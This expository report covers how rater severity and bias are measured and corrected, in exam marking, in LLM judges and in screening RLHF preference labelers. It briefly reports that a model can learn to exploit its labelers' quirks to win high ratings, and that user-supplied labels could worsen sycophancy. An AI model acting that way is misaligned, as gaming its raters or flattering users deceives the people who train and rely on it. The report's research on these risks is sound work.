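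The gold-labeled sample used to audit a labeler should cover each kind of task the labeler will do. When Borman had 146 students rate people in two different jobs, their leniency or severity in one job did not carry over to the other, and their accuracy carried over only moderately (ICC = 0.46). A labeler who is lenient or accurate on one task may therefore not be so on another. The same gold-labeled items can also be used for practice with feedback, the part of the managers' training most likely to have made them more accurate.

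## Examiners whose severity is measured and corrected

Exam boards already check examiners against gold labels during ordinary marking. In summer 2025, students in England produced more than 17 million exam scripts, and the boards filled about 73,000 examiner contracts to mark them, according to Ofqual, England's exam regulator. A student whose essay goes to a strict examiner could get a lower grade than if it had gone to a lenient one. Boards try to prevent this by testing their examiners, and researchers have developed a statistical model that estimates each examiner's severity and removes its effect from the scores.

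### Qualifying tests and hidden scripts

ETS is the American organization behind the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) recommends the following procedure for essays and other open-ended answers:

1. Several experts agree on a score for each of a set of sample responses. These consensus scores serve as gold labels.
2. Trainee raters study the scoring guide and the samples. They also have bias training, which includes time to think about their own leanings.
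3. Trainees take a qualifying test on pre-scored responses, ideally from every point on the scale. Those who fail often get a second attempt. After that, ETS may retrain or dismiss them.
4. During live scoring, the system mixes in pre-scored responses. In one program about every 20th response was a check of this kind, and in another every tenth. Senior staff also rescore some of each rater's work.
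5. Raters who fall below the required accuracy get more training or stop scoring. ETS may also replace the scores they have already given.

A handful of hidden responses is too few to judge one rater by. A rater who is right 80% of the time will get six or fewer out of ten right about 12% of the time. ETS therefore recommends adding up each rater's results over time as well as giving feedback during the session.

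One ETS program checked for drift in its whole pool of raters by mixing old responses from 2,000 candidates with new ones, without telling the raters which were which. If responses that had received a 2 now averaged more than 2.25 or less than 1.75, staff investigated. An AI developer could do the same with old preference labels to see whether a team's standards had changed.

British exam boards call their hidden items "seeds". Ofqual's *Exam marking* (2018) explains that senior examiners agree on a definitive mark for each seed and a tolerance around it. A one-mark question would probably have no tolerance. On an eight-mark question with a definitive mark of 6, the board might accept 5, 6 or 7. If an examiner goes outside the tolerance, the software stops them from marking that question until a team leader has reviewed their work. Examiners who fail repeatedly can be permanently barred from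 marking the question. At the Welsh board WJEC, examiners mark eight seeds for each question, according to its *Marking of examination scripts*.

For longer essays, boards sometimes also send part of an examiner's work to a second person who doesn't know the first mark, and a third person settles any large difference between the two marks. Ofqual considers these blind checks more objective than the older practice of having a team leader review an examiner's marks, because team leaders tend to agree with a mark they can see. A senior labeler who reviews a colleague's labels could be influenced in the same way.

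### What the tests can and can't identify

A qualifying test is useful only if it predicts how accurately raters will score afterwards. Ricker-Pedley (2011), in *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, had 45 raters score 75 GRE responses as a test and then another 100 as if for a live exam. Raters who did better on the test were more accurate afterwards. Even a ten-response test classified 87% of the raters the same way as the full test, though it classified about six of the 45 differently. The link may be weaker in a real exam, where conditions vary more.

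In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) studied how long the benefit of a calibration test lasted for 46 experienced raters, who each scored up to 630 essays. A test on the first day influenced scoring for at least three days, so they concluded that daily tests might be unnecessary. New raters might need them more often.

Both studies concern accuracy, but a rater can be accurate enough to pass and still be consistently generous or harsh. Suppose one examiner always gives one mark too many on eight-mark questions and another always gives one too few. Both stay within a one-mark tolerance on every seed, but over ten questions their totals for the same student would differ by 20 marks out of 80.

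Exam boards can reduce the effect of any one examiner's bias by sending each of a student's answers to a different examiner, as many now do with on-screen marking. If ten examiners each mark one answer and are each off by one mark in a random direction, the typical error in the student's total is about 3 marks, compared with 10 if one such examiner marked all ten answers. This turns the examiners' biases into random error, but it doesn't help if most of them are too strict.

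### How much of a score comes from the rater?

Hoyt and Kerns (1999), in *Magnitude and Moderators of Bias in Observer Ratings*, reviewed 79 psychological studies and found that rater bias accounted for an average of 37% of the variation in scores. Bias this large would weaken any correlation between the scores and another measure. Even if the other 63% were all real differences between the people rated, a true correlation of 0.50 would shrink to about 0.40.

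Trained examiners can differ much less in severity. In the four sets of English-language student essays used in *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), the two trained raters' average scores differed by only about 1% of the scale. Preference labelers may be closer to the raters in Hoyt and Kerns's review than to these examiners. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, point out that testing companies employ large pools of highly trained raters, many of them long-term, while AI developers often hire from crowdsourcing sites or for temporary projects.

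### Separating severity from ability

The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989, estimates how severe each rater is and how good each candidate is at the same time. The version in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people's use of AI at work, is:

log(probability of a score / probability of the next lower score) = ability − task difficulty − rater severity − step difficulty

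The left side is the log-odds of the higher score. Step difficulty is included because getting from 4 to 5 may be harder than getting from 2 to 3. All the terms on the right are on one scale, so a rater one unit more severe has the same effect as a task one unit harder.

Take a pass-or-fail task with a task difficulty and step difficulty of 0. A candidate with an ability of 1 has log-odds of 1 with a rater of severity 0, which means a 73% chance of passing. With a rater of severity 1, the log-odds are 0 and the chance is 50%. Adding the rater's severity back to the log-odds removes the difference:

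| Candidate | True ability | Rater's severity | Chance of passing | Log-odds | Log-odds plus severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A | 1.0 | 1 | 50% | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 62% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the strict rater scores A and the lenient one scores B, B is more likely to pass despite being the weaker candidate. The corrected values correctly rank A above B.

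Nobody knows the severities or abilities beforehand, so software chooses the values that make all the recorded scores as probable as possible. Each candidate has only a few scores, so the corrected result still contains noise. In the 1990s, ETS piloted the model as a quality check on the Test of Written English (Linacre, Marr and Myford, 1996, *Reader Calibration and Its Potential Role in Equating*).

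Some versions give each rater their own step difficulties, which can identify raters who stick to the middle of the scale. This habit would hide differences between good and bad answers even if the rater's average score were right.

### Does training remove differences in severity?

Examiners can still differ in severity after training, and the model corrects for those differences. Eckes, of the institute that runs the TestDaF German exam, cites three studies in which differences in severity remained after specific rater training: Lumley and McNamara (1995), Weigle (1998) and Barrett (2001). In a fourth study, differences within groups of raters persisted over three years.

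Experience doesn't necessarily remove differences between raters either. Davis (2014) cites research by Weigle and by Lim in which essay raters became more consistent with themselves as they gained experience, but not necessarily with each other. Frame-of-reference training, which made managers' ratings more accurate, may therefore still leave raters with different standards.

Some evidence suggests that short training can weaken other influences on raters. In *The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment* (2019), 82 untrained raters judged 112 recordings from an English-speaking test. Their backgrounds and attitudes helped explain about 20% of the variation in their scores, and the strongest predictor was whether they were native speakers. Brief online training greatly reduced these influences. However, the researchers trained only a subsample of unusually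 severe or lenient raters, who might have moved toward the average on a second test anyway. The benefit may also be short-lived.

Training could also target each rater's own biases. Wigglesworth (1993), in *Exploring bias analysis as a tool for improving rater consistency*, used the Rasch model to measure how each rater's judgments varied between two versions of a speaking test and between the scoring criteria. The raters saw their results before scoring another round, and Wigglesworth compared their biases in the two rounds. A decrease in bias would not prove that the feedback worked, because regression to the mean or extra practice could also explain it. A stronger study would withhold the feedback from a random half of the raters.

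*Examining the Perceived Effectiveness of Rater Feedback* surveyed 36 ETS raters, who found feedback most useful when it was immediate, concise and specific about why a score was wrong. A report that a rater is 0.4 units too severe would be concise, but it would not be immediate or explain why any score was wrong.

Eckes quotes McNamara's (1996) advice to train raters to be consistent with themselves, rather than identical to one another, and to deal with the remaining differences statistically. This is sensible because a statistical model can easily subtract a steady bias, but it can't reliably measure the severity of an examiner who is harsh on some days and generous on others.

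### What correction needs

The model only works if the raters' work overlaps. If one examiner marks only Monday's candidates, another marks only Tuesday's, and Monday's scores are higher, a more lenient examiner and better candidates would explain the gap equally well. Having both examiners mark the same 50 scripts would help to separate these explanations. Not every pair of examiners has to share scripts, because the model can compare two examiners through a third who shares scripts with both. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe collecting three to five ratings per answer but warn that this isn't enough if separate groups of raters never score the same material.

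Severity also has to be stable. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* notes that it can drift and needs monitoring.

Even with good overlap and stable raters, the model can't detect severity that all of them share. Suppose every rater becomes one unit stricter and every candidate becomes one unit better. Ability minus severity stays the same, so every score is as likely as before. The scores therefore show only how strict raters are relative to one another, and a board needs gold labels to detect that the whole pool is too strict.

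A single severity value per rater also can't correct a bias that depends on the candidate. If an examiner is harsh only toward informal writing, the model would estimate a moderate overall severity, then raise formal writers' scores unnecessarily and informal writers' scores too little. Eckes cites studies that found severity varied significantly with the candidate, the type of task or the scoring criterion. Researchers can add a term for each combination of rater and group, but only for groups they thought to record and with enough ratings in each.

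### Language models as examiners

Sunkavalli applied the model to 12 language models that graded 977 practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times each. The most lenient model (Llama 3.3 70B) averaged 30 points above the human scores on the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, and the strictest (Claude Sonnet 4.6) averaged 189 points below.

This difference of 219 points hardly showed in the usual statistics. All 12 models' scores had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with the human scores. Taking 200 points off every essay would not change a model's correlation, so a school that chose a model by this measure could fail many students by accident.

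The models' severity also changed with each update:

| Update | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Students whose essays went to Sonnet 4.6 instead of 4.5 would have appeared to get much worse at writing. A drift check like the one at ETS would catch most such changes. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions gave at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five shifts, while detecting the smallest took about 100 essays.

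Averaging a model's repeated grades for the same essay made its scores more consistent, but not as accurate as those of trained people. Correcting for severity by subtracting each model's average error, estimated from 100 human-scored essays, reduced the typical error only from 191 to 160 points. The remaining error includes differences in how the models scored particular essays, along with faults in the human scores.

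Severity may also depend on how good an essay is. The models averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below for the strongest fifth. Part of this pattern is an artifact, since essays with the highest human scores include some that got lucky with their grader. Sunkavalli therefore checked the English essays, using one rater's scores to sort them and the other's to measure the models' errors. The pattern held for all 11 models on two of the four sets of essays, was absent on the third, and was reversed on the fourth. Where it holds, subtracting the same number from every score would still leave scores too high for weak essays and too low for strong ones.

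### AI judges and human raters of AI output

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) applied the same statistical model to ratings of machine-written text instead of student essays. Their paper, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared 17 small AI judges with eight human raters. Both groups scored 1,600 summaries of news articles for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the article. The researchers fitted the model to each group separately, then calculated how far each score was from the model's prediction. Large gaps mark cases where raters disagree or behave oddly even after the correction for severity.

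Human raters and AI judges agreed moderately about which summaries were good (a correlation of 0.37) but much less about which cases were hard to judge (0.15). When only expert humans and the larger AI judges were compared, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was only 0.09 for difficulty. AI judges had more trouble than people with factual consistency and less with coherence. A developer who has corrected AI judges for severity would therefore still need to check how well they judge factual consistency. These judges had at most 14 billion parameters, so stronger ones may have different weaknesses.

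Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, looked for leanings that depend on the case. They had nine language models rate social media comments for hatefulness and placed them on a scale built from the ratings of 11,143 people. All nine labeled comments hateful more readily than the median human rater did. Sachdeva and Boudol then added a term to the model for each combination of AI rater and targeted group:

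log-odds of a more hateful rating = comment's hatefulness − question difficulty − rater severity − step difficulty − adjustment for the targeted group

Of the 126 adjustments, 82 were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about 13 even at the loosest threshold used. All nine AI raters rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their overall severity would predict, and they generally rated comments about gay people as less hateful than it would predict. Correcting for overall severity would not remove these differences.

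The adjustments show that the AI raters differ from people, but not which of them is right, because human ratings set the scale. If human raters tend to overlook hostility toward Muslims, an AI rater that notices it would appear biased.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings OpenAI had collected for research on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a program that copied an article's first three sentences. Some raters were consistently lenient or severe, and one kept unusually close to the middle of the scale. Among the language models, one trained without human feedback had the highest raw average. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human writers.

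If that is right, the choice of raters hid the benefit of the training method under study. But the result is fragile. Many summaries had scores from only one rater, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each source because a joint model didn't work with their data. Separate models don't automatically share a zero point, so comparing sources across models is risky. The two researchers describe the work as a proof of concept.

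### Severity and preference labels

All these raters gave scores. Preference labelers choose between two answers, and for them severity cancels out. If a labeler judges both answers equally strictly and picks the better one, the Bradley-Terry formula gives:

log-odds of preferring A = (quality of A − severity) − (quality of B − severity) = quality of A − quality of B

A harsh labeler and a generous one would thus produce the same labels, and an audit of severity would be a waste of money. What matters is whether a labeler favors a feature that only one of the answers has. For a liking for length, the formula becomes:

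log-odds of preferring A = difference in quality + weight × difference in length

If labelers judge many of the same pairs, an auditor can estimate how much more weight one person gives to length than another and correct for that difference. But if they all give length the same weight, the auditor can't tell from the labels whether they share a bias or longer answers really are better. The auditor can use doctored pairs, such as the one with the padded answer about exercise, to distinguish between these explanations.

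## Screening tests for people who label preferences

In OpenAI's early experiments with preference labels, paid labelers often disagreed with the researchers. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers bought labels through Scale AI, a company that supplies annotators, and explained the task with written instructions and about 100 examples. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the labelers agreed with the researchers 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. Each comparison had four options, so random guesses would agree 25% of the time.

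In a 2020 project on summarization, researchers worked more closely with their labelers, giving them detailed instructions, answering questions and commenting on their work. Researchers and labelers then agreed 77% of the time. These labelers chose between two summaries, where guessing gives 50%, so the improvement over the first project is smaller than the raw percentages suggest. Corrected for chance as in Cohen's kappa, agreement was 0.17 or 0.28 in the first project and 0.54 in the second. The difference is still large, although the tasks also differed.

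### OpenAI's test for InstructGPT

InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, had to handle a much wider range of requests, some of them on sensitive subjects. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain that they wanted labelers who could spot harmful answers and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. Candidates took a test with four parts:

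1. **Flagging.** Candidates marked text that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as violent, sexual or political content. The researchers had marked the same text and measured agreement.
2. **Ranking.** Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
3. **Writing.** Candidates answered sensitive prompts that called for a careful response. The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
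4. **Self-assessment.** Candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

Ouyang and colleagues set cut-offs of 75% agreement on both flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for writing. They treated these as soft limits and made the final choice by judgment, using anonymized results. They hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork.

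The researchers kept the team small to stay in close contact with it, partly through a shared chat room. But in a team of 40, each person supplies 2.5% of the labels on average, so a few people with the same leaning can have a noticeable effect. To save money, the researchers had only one contractor label most comparisons, which left no second label to reveal a mistake.

### Agreement with and without the test

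Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same vendors, without giving them the test, to see whether people who had produced no training data would like the model. The 2019 paper had warned that a model can learn to exploit the quirks of its labelers, who will then rate it highly. The second group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, which is some reassurance that this had not happened.

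The unscreened labelers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points), and the screened ones 72.6% (±1.5). This doesn't prove that the test made labelers worse, because nobody assigned people to the two groups at random, and the groups may have judged different answers. People who are good at noticing harmful content may also have more to disagree about, because they have to decide how serious each problem is. And the unscreened group could have agreed more often because its members shared a bias.

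The comparison shows that labelers from these vendors could reach similar agreement without passing the test, so the 73% figure is no evidence that screening worked. A proper trial would test every applicant, hire some who failed, and have everyone hired label the same pairs without knowing their test results. Researchers could then check whether the test predicted accuracy on gold labels.

Another check split the screened labelers into five groups. Reward models trained on four groups predicted the remaining group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose choices they were trained on. The small gap suggests that the models learned little that was specific to a few individuals. But all five groups had passed the same screening test, so this check could not detect a bias that the test had selected for.

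Anthropic took a different approach for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the AI, on the theory that good writers would be good judges, and did not filter them by agreement. The company hoped that a large, diverse set of labels would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. Its researchers later found that they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

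### Selecting people who agree with the researchers

OpenAI's test could select people for sharing the researchers' opinions as well as for having good judgment. Suppose a test has 100 pairs of answers. In 60 pairs one answer is clearly better, and in 40 the choice is a matter of taste. Two equally careful candidates each get 54 of the clear pairs right. The first shares the researchers' taste and matches their choices on 32 of the remaining pairs, while the second matches them on 16. Their totals are 86 and 70, so a cut-off of 75 rejects the second candidate for having different taste.

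A 75% cut-off can also be hard to meet. In the 2020 summarization project, researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. If a test used equally difficult pairs and treated a colleague's labels as the correct answers, a typical researcher could have failed it.

The researchers' preferences can also reach the model through the instructions they give labelers. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a question had a clear answer. When asked what happens if somebody fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they told labelers to reward humility about what is known. Labelers who followed that instruction would have matched the researchers' labels, so an audit against those labels would have found nothing wrong.

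Standards also vary between developers, so a labeler who is accurate by one company's standard could be inaccurate by another's. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta told the people who wrote example answers to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness.

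Google researchers compared experts' gold safety labels with ordinary raters' majority verdicts on 350 conversations between people and a chatbot (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). The two differed for 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert considered the conversation unsafe and the majority considered it safe, and in the other 4% it was the reverse. A rater who always sided with the majority would match the experts 66% of the time and fail a screening test with a 75% cut-off. The experts may have noticed real dangers that the crowd missed, or they may have had a lower threshold for calling something unsafe.

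### Beliefs and backgrounds

Ratings of contested content can vary greatly with the rater's beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 social media posts and then answer questions about their attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), as did more conservative people (−0.44). Black raters found these posts slightly more offensive than white raters did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups' ratings of how racist the posts were did not differ significantly.

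Beliefs therefore predicted these ratings better than race did. Because the researchers chose the posts to bring out such differences, the correlations would probably be weaker for everyday preference labels, such as choosing between two recipes. In a second study with 173 raters and 571 posts, raters with more racist beliefs again tended to give anti-Black posts lower ratings. More conservative raters were also more likely to consider posts in African American English offensive.

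Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, looked at a wider range of countries. They collected 16,299 ratings from 1,096 volunteers in 87 countries. One task was to judge how acceptable various actions are, using 300 examples from an existing dataset called Social Chemistry. The researchers then calculated how closely each group's average ratings matched the dataset's original labels and GPT-4's answers. These are some of the results by where the volunteers had lived longest:

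| Group of countries | Ratings | Correlation with the original labels | Correlation with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Confucian | 528 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Baltic | 140 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| African Islamic | 316 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Latin American | 281 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that the datasets and models they examined agree most with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Part of the gap may be an artifact of sample size. English-speaking countries supplied about 28 ratings per example and Latin America fewer than one, and averages of few ratings are noisier, which lowers their correlation with anything else. Sample size can't explain the whole gap, because the Baltic group had even fewer ratings and a high correlation. The researchers also favored examples likely to divide people, so the table overstates how much groups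 differ on ordinary questions.

Looking at one demographic category at a time can hide some differences between raters. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyzed safety ratings of chatbot conversations and found that younger raters were more likely to call a conversation unsafe. Ethnicity mattered only in combination with other factors. For example, South Asian women were more likely than white raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. A developer who balanced a team by ethnicity alone could miss these differences. If money is short, the paper recommends hiring more raters and giving each of them fewer items.

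InstructGPT's labelers were not representative of its users. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about three-quarters were under 35 and nearly 90% had a university degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. These figures make it risky to treat the labels as the preferences of people in general, though they don't show that the labels were biased.

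### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can also recruit people with a range of views and record who disagrees, instead of looking for people who agree. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, designed a system for this and tried it on toxic online comments. It works in four steps:

1. A model learns from the existing labels how each individual labeler tends to judge comments.
2. The developer chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men, with equal numbers from four ethnic groups.
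3. For a new comment, the system draws labelers who fit those seats and predicts how each of them would rate it.
4. The system repeats the draw many times and combines the predicted verdicts.

Suppose 80% of the people a comment targets would call it toxic, but only 40% of everybody else would. If the targeted group makes up a tenth of the labelers, 44% of the pool would call the comment toxic, so a majority vote would not flag it. If the group has half the seats on the jury, the share rises to 60% and the system flags the comment.

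Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of nonbinary people in the original dataset. These choices changed 14% of the system's verdicts. The system also predicted individual labelers' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one answer for everybody.

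The same approach could in principle predict each labeler's choice between two chatbot answers. It makes the value judgment visible, since the developer has to state whose opinions count. But it needs records of who gave each label and that person's background. It can't represent groups that supplied no labels, and its predictions for a small group may depend on a handful of people. It also doesn't correct errors that all labelers make.

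### What a cheap test can remove

The case for screening is stronger when the problem is carelessness. In the safety study by Aroyo and colleagues, 123 people rated all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Checks like these take almost no effort, require no gold labels, and don't penalize anybody for an unusual opinion.

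Careless labels weaken a reward model even if they don't favor either answer. Suppose attentive labelers pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, and 15% of labels come from people who choose at random. The better answer then wins only 75.5% of comparisons (0.85 × 80% + 0.15 × 50%). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its lead in the reward model shrinks from 1.39 points to 1.13. Removing the careless labelers would restore the rate to 80%, while collecting more labels from the same pool would only give a more precise estimate of the 75.5%.

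A short test can also check whether candidates understand the language, follow instructions and know enough about the subject. When people label code or medical advice, a lack of skill may be a bigger problem than bias. But attentive people can still judge poorly or differently from others. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 workers from the crowdsourcing site Prolific assessed AI answers. The study included attention checks, yet individual workers agreed only weakly with the average of the others (alpha of 0.32).

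Repeating items can reveal raters who have no settled judgment. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one rater had scored the same short chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In a second dataset, raters scored how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points.

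However, removing inconsistent people can change the results. In that second dataset, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistent raters' scores lean in one direction. But someone who scores almost every prompt near 100 will look consistent even if they give the prompts little thought, so the filter may partly select strict raters.

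Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency, so a questionnaire about them could not replace repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering raters with repeated items leads to a better reward model. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2020 project had already tried cleaning up a dataset by leaving out low-confidence labels, which generally didn't help to train the reward model.

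### Recruitment and monitoring in 2025 and 2026

Most labelers are paid workers in managed systems, often crowdworkers or contractors, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe. *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists the usual ways of checking their labels: comparing labelers with one another and mixing in tasks with known answers. If quality is too low, developers retrain the labelers or discard the worst data. Exam boards use much the same tools, but preference labels often have no correct answer to check against.

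Vendors may also have to meet a target for each batch of work. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a set of labels about harmful answers, a vendor employed 70 full-time crowdworkers. The researchers inspected samples and accepted a batch only if agreement reached 90%. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Such a target makes labelers more consistent, but it also gives the vendor a reason to teach them what the inspectors want.

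Research projects in 2025 used very different kinds of labelers. *HumanAgencyBench* hired crowdworkers, while *Omni-Reward* relied on a small group of PhD students, who reached an alpha of 0.70. But *Omni-Reward* removed 38% of its samples, including 15% on which the students could not agree. If the researchers calculated alpha after these removals, it overstates how much the students agreed on the original samples.

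*Users as Annotators* proposes collecting comparisons from ordinary users, with built-in quality control. This would widen the range of people whose preferences count. It could also make sycophancy worse if users judge answers to their own questions, as Shapira and colleagues suspect.

These projects don't show how the largest AI companies choose their labelers today, and OpenAI may have changed its procedure since InstructGPT. Outsiders can't easily check. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the available preference datasets don't reliably identify who gave each label. The datasets usually contain nothing about workload, breaks or what the labelers had seen earlier.

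Published papers often leave out the agreement figures too. Jafari and colleagues cite a review which found that most major RLHF papers gave none in their methods sections. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. They found that agreement values were substantially underreported. Other gaps were easier to count:

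| Detail | Share of tasks for which papers reported it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Written guidelines, released with the paper | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training for annotators | 18.7% |

Studies in which people evaluated a model's output reported less than studies that built datasets. Some researchers may have trained their annotators without mentioning it, so the low figure doesn't prove that training is rare. But readers can't judge whether a test or a course improved the labels if the paper doesn't mention either. Reporting improved until conferences introduced a checklist in 2022, then leveled off.

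Asking raters better questions can sometimes improve agreement without replacing any of them. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately. A developer who blamed the workers for the original disagreement might have dismissed people who were only weighing the two qualities differently.

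### The workers' interests

Wrongly rejecting a good labeler hurts the labeler, who loses paid work, more than the developer, who loses a little quality. This mistake is common with short tests. A candidate who would agree with the researchers on 80% of pairs in the long run has about a 20% chance of scoring below 75% on a test with 20 pairs, and about a 9% chance on one with 100. A second attempt, which ETS often gives its essay raters, would reduce these errors. A longer test would be fairer if developers paid candidates for their time.

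Testing beliefs is harder to defend. Even with a correlation as strong as the one Sap and colleagues found, a company that used a questionnaire about beliefs would misjudge many people. If it rejected the half of its applicants who scored highest for racist beliefs, roughly three in ten of them would still rate the anti-Black posts as more racist than the typical applicant did. The company would also turn away more conservatives than liberals. And once applicants knew the questionnaire affected hiring, they could easily guess the desired answers. Having them rate sample posts would be fairer and more accurate, because the company needs to know how they label.

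Ouyang and colleagues wanted a diverse team but could not legally hire people by demographic criteria, so they asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could identify. Aroyo and colleagues collected demographic details with consent after people had finished rating, and let them skip any question. An AI company could also keep such information from managers who decide on pay and dismissal. A company that uses jury learning would need some of this sensitive data, which an ordinary test would not require. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against pressing researchers to collect such data where it is unnecessary or unsafe.

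Even a neutral check can affect groups unequally. Aroyo and colleagues removed six of 29 Black raters, five of 30 white raters and none of 22 Latino raters. These numbers are too small to show that the check was unfair, but a company that screens thousands of people could find out whether its test removes some groups more often than others, and why.

Testing labelers' mental state would be even more intrusive. If strain changes their preferences, a company might want to test their mood or stress before each shift. Workers who could lose a day's pay by admitting to distress would have good reason to hide it, as trainee therapists did when they feared that their institute was assessing them. If the company instead looked for drift in the labels, it could shorten shifts or rotate tasks without asking anyone to disclose a health problem.

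Low agreement may also be the developer's fault. In the BeaverTails project, labelers and researchers at first disagreed about what counted as a harmless answer, including how an AI should discuss gun control or marijuana legalization. The researchers concluded that their own criteria were too simple, and agreement rose by about 15% after they changed them. If they had instead dismissed the labelers who disagreed with them, they would have punished people for a badly designed task and left the task unchanged.

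## Psychiatrists who were calibrated and still disagreed

When ordinary labelers disagree, a developer might turn to experts. Jafari and colleagues tried this in mental health, where a bad answer from a chatbot can lead to a death. Their three certified psychiatrists practiced with the rating scales together and still scored the same answers very differently. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold different clinical principles, which better calibration could not reconcile. The disagreement is clear from their data, but this explanation for it is much less certain.

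### Scoring 360 answers

The researchers wrote 90 prompts in the voice of users with mental health problems. The prompts covered ten risks, such as encouraging suicidal thoughts, colluding with delusions or punishing ADHD behavior. The prompts varied in how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90, for a total of 360 answers.

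After the 90-minute calibration session, each psychiatrist scored every answer alone, without knowing which model had written it. That made 1,080 annotations, each with scores on eight factors. On every factor, 1 is the worst score and 5 the best, so a 5 for severity of harm means no foreseeable harm.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Rater A's average | Rater B's average | Rater C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
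| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
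| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every ICC is poor by the usual convention. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores would raise them only to between 0.22 and 0.56. The widest gap between two psychiatrists' average scores is 1.69 points, on how clearly an answer explains the chatbot's limits and recommends professional help.

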